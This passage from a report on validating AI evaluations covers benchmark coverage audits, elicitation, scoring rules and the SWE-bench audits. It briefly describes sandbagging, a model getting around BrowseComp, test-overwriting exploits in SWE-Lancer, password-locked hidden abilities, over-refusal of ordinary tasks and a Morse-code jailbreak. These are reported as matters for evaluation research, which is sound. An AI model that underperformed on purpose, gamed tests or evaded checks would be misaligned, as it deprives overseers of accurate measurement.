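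Audits of this kind have found faults. Martone and Sireci (2009) describe Webb's study of mathematics tests in four American states. The items were spread fairly evenly over the objectives they tested, but many objectives had no items, and the items were generally less demanding than the objectives. In Florida, Hassler and colleagues found enough items for every mathematics standard in grades 5, 7 and 9. But in the grade 9 standard on data analysis and probability, only 24 percent of the items were as demanding as the objectives. A student could have answered about seven of its nine items correctly without working at the expected level, which a count of items per topic would not have shown.

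Martone and Sireci note two weaknesses in the method. A broad objective counts as covered even if its single item tests only a small part of it, and averaging the reviewers' ratings can hide disagreement about what an item measures. Forte adds that the original criteria don't count items that match no objective, and recommends reporting the share of items that do match. Achieve, an organization with a rival method based on discussion among experts, rejected numerical indexes altogether, arguing that there is "no mathematical formula for matching a test to standards". The indexes are still useful for locating gaps, provided someone then reads the items.

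### Auditing AI benchmarks

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is a similar audit for AI regulation. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act lists what developers should consider when assessing a powerful model for serious risks. Prandi and colleagues took 13 capabilities from it, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to make things up. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities that the question tested.

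They found no questions on three capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and AI research and development. Several others had almost none.

| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several media, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 |
| Control of physical systems | 277 |
| Tool use | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
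| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading oversight; self-replication; AI research | 0 each |

Even the largest count, 9,502 questions, is misleading, because most of them come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and only describe something visual, such as a geometry diagram, in words. The counts for propensities are misleading too. More than 100,000 questions count as tests of a tendency to make things up, mostly because a wrong answer to any factual question could be made up.

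These figures do well on one of Webb's criteria and badly on another. If the 13 capabilities are the objectives, ten have at least one question, so the range is 77 percent, which is easily acceptable. The balance over those ten is only 0.29, because one capability has 81 percent of the questions. Neither number reflects how much each gap matters. A school can leave half its geometry objectives out of one year's test without much harm, but a regulator who needs to know whether a model can evade oversight can't learn that from the model's results on the other twelve capabilities.

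The audit supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. All six benchmarks consist of questions with set answers, a format poorly suited to testing self-replication. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding and mathematics benchmarks. Their corpus also lacks the SecureBio tests, an obvious place to look for questions on biological threats, although their own survey lists these among the tests used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Caban overstates the finding as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", when the audit covered only six benchmarks.

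The classification may also have missed some questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597, and Gemini's labels agreed well with theirs (κ = 0.75 for capabilities). But if only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of that size would probably contain none. The check is therefore weak evidence of how reliably Gemini recognizes the rarest and most worrying types of question. Even so, these six benchmarks are far from enough to assess the risks on the list, because the gaps are so large that even many missed questions would not fill them.

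An official list is little help to someone with a particular use in mind. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this purpose, covering about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a use, such as "organic chemistry", and a language model writes three sample test questions for it in different formats, because a question resembles other questions more closely than a short description does. The tool finds the items closest in meaning to these samples, and a language model removes the clearly unrelated ones. The search takes about five seconds.

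Ten specialists in language technology checked the results, with three of them rating each item. On a scale from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for relevant, the average was 0.96 for school-type topics and 0.74 for concrete applications. Those averages are inflated because, for both groups, Diddee and colleagues chose the ten searches that a language model had rated best. Searches suggested by other specialists, which were not selected this way, averaged 0.70. Agreement between the raters was fairly low, mostly because they differed over whether an item was relevant or only partly relevant.

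Diddee and colleagues looked for gaps in benchmark coverage by changing one detail of a search at a time. When they searched for items on writing a function in Python, a language model judged 87 percent of the results fully relevant. The figure was 74 percent for C++, 29 percent for Java and 10 percent for Go. A model's "code generation" score on these benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about a few languages. The percentages describe only the top search results, so they don't measure exactly how many Go items exist. But a plain keyword search showed the same trends, so the gaps are probably in the benchmarks and not just in the search method.

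Covering the right topic is not enough, because items on the same topic can rank models differently. In a further experiment, Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, once with that benchmark and once with the items their tool had found. They kept only searches whose results people had judged at least partly relevant, and accounted for disagreement caused by small samples. Some rankings hardly changed, while others partly reversed. On Hinduism, the top models on a multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on items that asked them to complete a passage.

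When they read the items, they found that some of these reversals came from differences in format or scoring, and others came from different ideas of the skill. For "solving puzzles", one set included a question about the colors of objects in a row, and the other included a request for help from someone new to crosswords. The firm could use such a tool to find candidate items for its own evaluation, but a developer would still have to read each one and decide whether solving it requires repairing a fault.

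## Fixing the conditions under which the system is tested

Two engineers at the firm could test the agent with the same model, the same 100 bugs and the same scoring rule and still get very different scores. One gives the agent the firm's usual coding instructions, a working command for running the tests, and an hour per bug. The other gives it only the bug report and stops it after ten minutes. The ten-minute score mostly shows how well the agent works under a tight time limit, which isn't part of the target.

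### How much the conditions can change a score

The computing budget can greatly affect an agent's score. Agents read and write tokens as they work, and evaluators usually cap the number per task to control costs. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that about 8 percent of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. With the smaller budget, an evaluator would have recorded those additional successes as failures, and readers would probably have attributed them to the model.

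The test computer affects scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by typing commands, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. That is often more than the gap between the top models on such leaderboards. For version 4.0, the makers of Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with generous resources to find limits that would not affect the results. The scaffold, or agent software, also affects scores, so Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists a score for each combination of model and scaffold.

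Some differences between scores are due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. Under the same setup, the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An engineer who changes the prompt, runs the test once and gains three points therefore doesn't yet know whether the new prompt helped.

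The firm's one-hour limit doesn't fix how much the agent can do, because the agent completes fewer steps when the supplier's servers are busy. Suppliers may also run the same model differently, for example by storing its internal numbers less precisely, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can materially change what the model can do. The firm should record the supplier, the model version, the time of each run and the number of tokens used, or it won't be able to explain a later change in the score.

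### Maximum, typical and comparative performance

The right test conditions depend on what the evaluator wants to know. A government worried about misuse, a firm about to use an agent and a buyer choosing between two agents should therefore run the same items under different conditions.

| Target | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum performance | Could a skilled attacker use this model to break into a network? | The best available prompts, tools and scaffold, a large budget, and no refusals |
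| Typical performance | How many of our bug reports will this agent fix? | The prompt, tools, limits and safeguards that users will have |
| Comparative performance | Which of these two agents is better at fixing bugs? | The same limits for both, and an equal chance to tune each |

Measuring maximum performance takes strong elicitation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, calls for the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also adjusts the elicitation effort to the access an attacker would have. If OpenAI planned to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), evaluators should train the model further, because attackers could do the same. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that attackers also differ in skill and computing resources.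 A claim about the most a system can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who would be using the system and with what resources.

The firm wants to know how the agent typically performs. It may still improve the prompt before the test, as long as its staff will use the improved prompt afterwards. But an engineer must not help the agent when it gets stuck, because nobody will be there to help when it merges code on its own.

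A fair comparison may require limits that lower every score. AISI measures progress on its cybersecurity tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI chose this cap to keep results comparable and acknowledges that it limits the models' success. The results therefore understate the most a model can do.

Models can be tested under the same limits with different prompts. The network treats grading outputs separately from generating them. Grading should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the graders. How strictly to standardize prompts and settings depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know how well one particular prompt works has to keep it fixed, but if the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits only one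 model is a poor test of the others.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well with GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. The paper found that such a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It instead searched the same pool of 20 questions for the best combination for each model. Similarly, a buyer comparing two coding agents could allow each the same number of prompt revisions on the same practice bugs. This is probably fairer than giving both a prompt written for one of them.

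### Running an elicitation experiment

An elicitation experiment starts with separate sets of items. The network suggests using two to five items to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final test. Nobody should look at the final items during tuning. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. If the firm split its 100 blueprint items this way and kept 25 for the final test, the margin of error around a score of 80 percent would be about 16 points, instead of 8 with all 100. The firm should therefore keep all 100 for the final test and prepare perhaps 60 other bugs from its thousands of old reports for exploration and tuning.

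It then runs the agent on the development bugs with the current prompt to establish a baseline, and reads the transcripts to find out why the agent failed. Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sort failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as those caused by a program that cuts off the end of the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR calls the rest tradeoffs, because a fix that helps on these tasks might do harm on others. For example, telling an agent to hurry would help if it checks every step until it runs out of tokens, but could make it careless on other tasks. METR describes these categories as reasoned guesses from experience, which it had not tested experimentally.

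The engineers change the prompt, tools or settings, rerun the system on the development bugs, and record what they changed, why, and what happened to the score. They should record unsuccessful changes too. AISI's researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments, and outsiders can use such a log to judge how hard the evaluators tried.

When the engineers run out of promising ideas or time, they freeze the protocol, including the model version, prompt, tools, settings, limits, safeguards and how to handle runs that go wrong. They run the system on the 100 test bugs only after the freeze. If the score is much higher on the development items than on the test items, METR regards this as a sign that the tuning fitted the development items too closely.

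METR allows evaluators to repair spurious failures during the final test, or even to count them as successes. That makes sense for a hazardous ability, where the serious mistake is to underrate the model. For the same reason, METR warns evaluators not to use their discretion to lower the score. The firm is more worried about overrating the agent. It should rerun the test on a bug if the test computer crashed, but count the bug as unfixed if the agent stops to ask a question that nobody will answer.

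Tuning prompts on the test bugs can inflate the score. Suppose the engineers try 20 prompts on the 100 test bugs, and each prompt has a 70 percent chance of fixing any bug. The scores will scatter around 70 percent with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best of the 20 will be about 78 percent on average. If the firm reports that score, about eight points of it are luck, and the winning prompt will fix about 70 percent of new bugs. Luck would usually add less in practice, because real prompts tend to fail on the same difficult bugs. But the engineers also raise the score by learning from the bugs they read. After seeing three faulty date filters, they may add "check the last day of every date range" to the prompt, which helps with those three more than with next year's reports.

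Luck could have played an even larger part in Li and colleagues' result, since there are 21,699 ways to choose up to five questions from 20. They chose the questions using a fifth of the transcripts and checked them on the rest. For three of the four models in this check, the chosen questions did at least as well as the older fixed set once the chosen set had three or four questions. For the fourth model, they did about equally well. Because these transcripts weren't used to choose the questions, the result is good evidence that the tuning didn't succeed merely by luck.

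Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. If the prompt gives the agent the wrong command for running the firm's tests, the agent can't check its own patches and might fix 55 bugs instead of 70. Correcting that one line would recover the other 15, but a manager who sees only the 55 will conclude that the agent isn't good enough. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have.

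### What published papers say about their conditions

Readers can't tell how hard an evaluator tried unless the paper says so, and few papers do. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. Their search matched 112,303 records, from which they used a language model to select 18,574 papers that reported quantitative tests of named models. They could obtain the full text of about a quarter of these.

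| What the full text states | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| When they ran the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applies | 1.2% |

In reasoning mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, which often improves the answer. Among papers on models with this mode, only 2.2 percent mention in the abstract whether it was on, and many readers read only the abstract.

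The papers also tended to test models that were no longer the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one on the market at the time of the test, using an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

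The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so their audit doesn't show which conclusions would change with a newer model or better elicitation. If a paper omits its settings, its tests may still have used good ones. The figures on missing settings are more useful than the estimate of the gap, because they don't depend on assumed test dates.

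Gringras and Salahshoor also show how modest losses could compound. If nine choices each preserve 90 percent of a model's performance and act independently, together they leave 0.9⁹, or 39 percent. In their worked example on SWE-bench Verified, nine downgrades reduce a published score of 80.8 percent to an estimated 9.9 percent. This drop doesn't measure the effect of elicitation alone, because the three steps based on direct measurements also switch to an older model, and the other six are estimates.

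### Why a result is a lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving after the test. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. In an example from *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers discovered only after a system's release that it would explain how to build a bomb if asked in Morse code.

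Success and failure count differently as evidence of a model's maximum performance. If a model breaks into a test network once, by its own work, it can do so. If it fails all 30 tasks in a random sample, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate on such tasks is below about 10 percent. But that limit applies only to the prompt, tools and budget used in the test. Another 300 failures under the same conditions would lower the limit, but wouldn't show what the model could achieve with a better scaffold.

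AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that these tests are meant to establish an upper bound. This is fair, because a developer who wants to call a model safe needs to know what it can't do. OpenAI says it accounts for the uncertainty and reassesses its evaluations as techniques change. METR comes closer to an upper estimate by trying to predict what moderate extra effort would achieve. It counts easily fixed failures as successes, adds a safety margin, and recommends asking another team to try to raise the score substantially. If a capable team with plenty of time fails, the estimate becomes more credible, though this isn't proof.

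The same caution now affects release decisions. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework. A developer can reach that conclusion without having seen the model do everything the level describes.

Reading a score as a lower bound on capability assumes that the successes are genuine, so memorized answers, lucky guesses and solution files left on the test computer all undermine that reading. The lower bound also doesn't apply to typical performance, which may well be worse on next year's bugs.

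### Refusals

A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious failures because a little further training would probably remove them. Someone who steals a model's weights could do that training, so an evaluator who counts refusals as inability would make a dangerous model look safe.

Refusals also lower scores on ordinary work. Together with cases in which the model exceeded its output limit, they make up much of the remaining error in Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the firm's agent refuses to repair a virus scanner because the bug report mentions malware, the bug stays unfixed, and the refusal counts against the agent's typical performance. A clearer prompt may solve the problem.

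Some refusals are hard to spot. METR's examples include models that wrongly claim they can't use the internet, and models that do part of a task and suggest somebody else finish it. A search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss many of these, so evaluators have to read some transcripts. The network also wants evaluators to record whether the model's safeguards were on and any attempts the evaluators made to bypass them.

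### Systems that recognize a test

AI systems can often detect when they are being tested, but evaluators may want to know how they behave when they are not. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. This shows that the models can recognize tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted.

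Recognizing a test is also different from acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one group of researchers who found that the two abilities vary independently, and another who found that models which say they are being tested behave much the same afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work in which models reacted more to safety tests than to capability tests, which is mildly reassuring for capability tests such as bug fixing. But a model may recognize a test without saying so, and the network notes that measuring this is an unsolved problem.

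When a model acts on its suspicion that it is being tested, the score can be wrong in either direction. The model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, so that a test of maximum performance underrates it. It may also look for a way around the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got around BrowseComp, a test of web research, by using the same reasoning ability that the test was meant to measure. In a test of typical performance, the agent may work more carefully than it does in ordinary use, or more recklessly because it thinks that nothing it breaks is real.

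Evaluators can check whether their methods would reveal a hidden ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to conceal abilities unless the user gives a password, and METR suggests testing an evaluation procedure on such a model. If the procedure misses a known ability, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Passing the check is less conclusive, because hidden abilities may be harder to find in a model that researchers did not train to hide them.

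*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that evaluators who find signs that a system recognized the test should publish a restricted claim instead of a capability score. For example, "the agent fixes 74 percent of our bugs" would become "the agent fixed 74 of 100 old bugs under conditions that it may have recognized as a test". The firm can make recognition less likely by sending the old bugs through its normal ticket system, running the agent on the computers it will use later, and removing labels such as "test item 14". These steps take little effort and also make the test more like the agent's future work.

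## Turning a response into an item score

After the final run, the firm has 100 patches to score. Under its target, a patch succeeds if it removes the fault and breaks nothing else. A scoring rule can reject a patch that succeeds (a false rejection) or accept one that doesn't (a false acceptance). Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, say that an evaluation has outcome validity if its verdicts match what the agent achieved. Seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed had flaws in outcome validity.

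### Answer keys and exact match

The simplest scoring rule is exact match, which accepts a response only if it is identical to a stored answer. If the item doesn't state the required format, exact match rejects correct answers written differently, such as "1/2" for "0.5". Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about format made models look 5.3 percent worse than they were.

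A looser rule searches the response for the stored answer. If the answer is 12, this rule also accepts "it is certainly not 12" and a reply that lists every number from 1 to 20. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop, used this rule for a few tasks whose stored answers were text from a database. An agent could pass those tasks by printing the whole database.

To validate either rule, experts should mark a sample of responses without seeing the rule's scores, and the evaluator should read every response where the experts' marks and the rule's scores differ. The experts should also answer some items without seeing the key, because the key may be wrong. A quicker first check is to run the rule on responses that deserve no credit, such as an empty reply, a list of all possible answers, and the right answer with "not" in front of it.

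An answer key is of little use for bug fixes, because two good developers seldom write identical patches.

### Software tests

Software tests run the code and check how it behaves. Unit tests check single functions, and end-to-end tests simulate a whole task, such as placing an order. Fuzz tests generate many inputs automatically and compare the program's output with that of a correct version. All of them credit any patch that behaves correctly on the cases they try, however it is written, but they miss faults in cases that nobody thought to include.

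In the KernelBench benchmark, models write code for graphics processors. Its fuzz tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or memory layout, so code that would fail on other layouts still passed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark overstated the share of correct code by 31 percentage points. More inputs of the same kind wouldn't have helped. For example, the function relu returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero will pass any number of tests on negative numbers.

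The agent must also be unable to change the tests. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced each test with a check that 1 equals 1 could score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs.

For each of its 100 bugs, the firm should confirm that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the original repair. It should also run the tests on a repair by someone who hasn't seen the tests, because the developer who made the original repair often wrote the tests too, with that repair in mind. The developers who tried out the items have already written such repairs. Finally, the firm should run the tests on a few deliberately wrong patches, such as one that only hides the error message.

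### The two SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built much like the firm's test. Its problems come from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Its patch has to pass all the tests, both those that fail until the issue is fixed and those that check that the rest of the program still works.

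Many of the original SWE-bench problems had unfair tests or vague descriptions. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This became a standard measure of coding ability, but by early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

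OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer had flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number, from the percentage |
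|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check additional functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One example of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make diagrams of a program show the types that its author had declared. The original repair happened to introduce a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. If a patch solves the problem using a function with a different name, the tests stop with an error before they check any diagrams.

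The example of wide tests comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original change fixed three issues in one function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so 59.4 percent isn't the rate of flawed problems for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. Even if the other 418 were sound, a model that failed all 82 would score at most 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

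An audit of problems that a model often fails is also likely to miss false acceptances, because they make a problem look solved. Zhu and colleagues cite separate research that found agents had passed 5.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. These errors, together with insufficient tests elsewhere in the set, made 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

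OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

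Contamination is especially damaging when the tests are narrow. A skilled programmer who has never read Django's release notes has no reason to choose the name `edit_only` and fails, while a model that remembers the notes passes. On such a problem the score measures memory, so a better programmer can score lower. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer meant better software development, stopped reporting them, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

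SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI preferred it because its models showed fewer and milder signs of contamination there, which is not evidence that the tests are good. Within eight months of the benchmark's early results, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgment. This review judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI put the figure at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

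Strict tests and missing requirements were common again, and some descriptions pointed models toward the wrong behavior. This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named such tests as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review found them in 4.1 percent, so the agents were much less likely to notice them.

The two results together show that models pass some broken tasks. If a model passes 80.3 percent of the tasks and 27.4 percent are broken, at least 7.7 percent must be both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be sound, but others could be incomplete fixes, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or remembered solutions. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the benchmark's flaws are harmless.

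According to OpenAI, the trouble arises because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them as a standard for every possible solution. The tests for the firm's old bugs have the same history, so it should expect the same flaws. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail that includes the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. That seems a reasonable requirement for a score that companies use to choose their tools, and the firm could keep the same records for its own manager.

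### What flawed tests do to a score

Suppose the agent really fixes 80 percent of the firm's bugs. On 20 percent of the items, the tests are so strict that they reject half of all correct patches. On another 10 percent, they are so weak that they accept half of all wrong ones. If these flaws are unrelated to how hard the bugs are, the tests reject 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percent of correct patches overall and accept 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 percent of wrong ones. The observed score is then

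0.8 × (1 − 0.10) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

In a test of 100 bugs, the average result would be:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch is correct | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Patch is wrong | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The error in an agent's score depends on how many bugs it fixes. An agent that fixed every bug would score only 90 percent, while one that fixed a third of them would score almost exactly a third, because the two kinds of mistake would cancel out. The flaws also shrink the difference between any two agents by 15 percent, so a real gap of 20 points would be measured as 17.

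The result changes if the flaws depend on difficulty. Suppose the hardest bugs have the strict tests, and the agent fixes only 40 percent of those bugs and 90 percent of the rest. It still fixes 80 percent overall, but the strict tests now reject four correct patches in a hundred instead of eight. An evaluator therefore can't correct a published score from the share of flawed tests alone.

The firm can do better by reading the patches. A developer who reviews the 27 failures will find eight correct fixes among them, which recovers most of the lost score with modest work. The wrong patch among the 73 passes is harder to find and matters more, since the agent would have merged it. A developer who checks 20 of the passes at random has only about a 27 percent chance of catching it. With only 73 passes, the firm can read them all before letting an agent work unreviewed.

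### Checks of the final state

Some tasks end with a change in a database, a website or a set of files. The scoring rule then compares the final state with the state a successful agent would leave. This gives credit for any route to that state but can miss damage elsewhere. An agent that books the right flight but also cancels another passenger's ticket will pass if the rule checks only the new booking. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise also checking what should stay the same. To score a fix for a bug that makes an import lose rows, the firm should run the import on a copy of its database and compare every table with its expected contents, including tables the import shouldn't change.

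An agent may also reach the expected state without any skill. τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the right response leaves the database unchanged. Doing nothing leaves it unchanged too, which is how a do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o. If the scoring rule also required the agent to tell the customer why the change was impossible, an agent that did nothing would fail these tasks.

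Designers sometimes score an item by checking for a sign of success that can also appear without it. In CVE-Bench, agents attack websites with known weaknesses. In one attack, the agent uses the command SLEEP to make the database pause, and the delay reveals whether the agent's guess about the database's contents was right. The scoring rule looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, where it can appear even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated the agents' performance by 32.5 percent.

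Even a check that scores responses correctly at first can go out of date. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, relied on live websites, and changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks. As a result, a leading open-source agent scored 28 points too low on the browser tasks.

One way to validate a state check is to write a script that performs the task correctly, then confirm that the script passes and that doing nothing fails. Experts should then read some transcripts, especially where the results look odd. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious of another CVE-Bench attack because agents succeeded at it every time. The attack was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server themselves.

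### Rubrics

No test or state check can score a treatment plan or a set of laboratory instructions, because many different answers would be acceptable, but experts can write a rubric for them. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute does this for instructions on scientific experiments. In one task, the model must explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants.

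The main score runs from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. To score 1, an answer must identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables and propose putting a resistant version of it into the plant's chloroplasts, whose genes don't spread through pollen. Higher levels require details of the laboratory work and of what to do if something goes wrong. The grader goes through the levels in order and stops at the first requirement the answer doesn't meet. A score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible, and a lower score means it lacks something essential.

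Stopping at the first failure loses information. Two answers that lack the same component may both score 2, even though adding it would have raised one to 3 and the other to 8. The institute therefore also gives partial credit, worth one to four points for each requirement, and reports it as a percentage. This lets evaluators see progress on tasks that no model can yet complete.

Partial credits alone would repeat the mistake in Biggs's history class, where a student got the top mark by listing facts about two kings without comparing them. A plan could earn most of the points and still be useless because it lacks one step. The main score prevents this, because no amount of extra detail can raise such a plan to 5. The firm has a similar need when it records harmful changes, because three misplaced buttons should never count as much as lost customer data. A developer could grade each bad patch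 with a short rubric, with a misplaced button at the lowest level and lost customer data at the highest.

Validating a rubric requires checking both whether graders apply it correctly and whether it describes good work. The institute's check mostly addresses the first question. For each task, two experts grade five answers chosen at random from those a grading model marked as feasible. On the petunia task, the experts lowered the score of more than 70 percent of the answers they checked. The rubric requires an answer to name the exact vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant), but the grading model often accepted a generic one.

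The experts kept strictly to the rubric, so their marks show that the grading model applied it too leniently, not that the plans would fail. If a competent biologist could easily choose a vector without being told, the requirement adds irrelevant difficulty, and the experts should delete it. Otherwise, they should add a sentence saying that a generic vector doesn't count. Pencharz and colleagues recommend this kind of revision, and they acknowledge that a few experts' opinions determined the threshold for "feasible". They also say it is unclear whether a high score means that the tested model would help someone in a real laboratory, where much of the work is finding out why an experiment failed.

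The check covered only answers that the grading model had accepted, so it couldn't reveal good answers that the model had rejected. The model probably does reject some good answers, because a valid method that isn't in the rubric gets a low score. OpenAI's first audit had the opposite bias because it covered only problems that a model had often failed. A fair sample for validation includes both accepted and rejected responses.

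### Model graders

Paying people to read thousands of long answers is expensive, so evaluators often have a language model apply the rubric. A model grader can recognize a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, which exact match can't. But Pencharz and colleagues found that their model grader sometimes credited an answer with information that wasn't in it, and that it couldn't check facts. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a model grader accepted an empty reply when the correct response was to say that the task had no answer.

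The institute runs its grader ten times on each answer and takes the median. This removes much of the chance variation, but it doesn't correct a consistent mistake, such as always accepting generic vectors. Pencharz and colleagues also suggest using graders from different model families, which helps only if those families make different mistakes.

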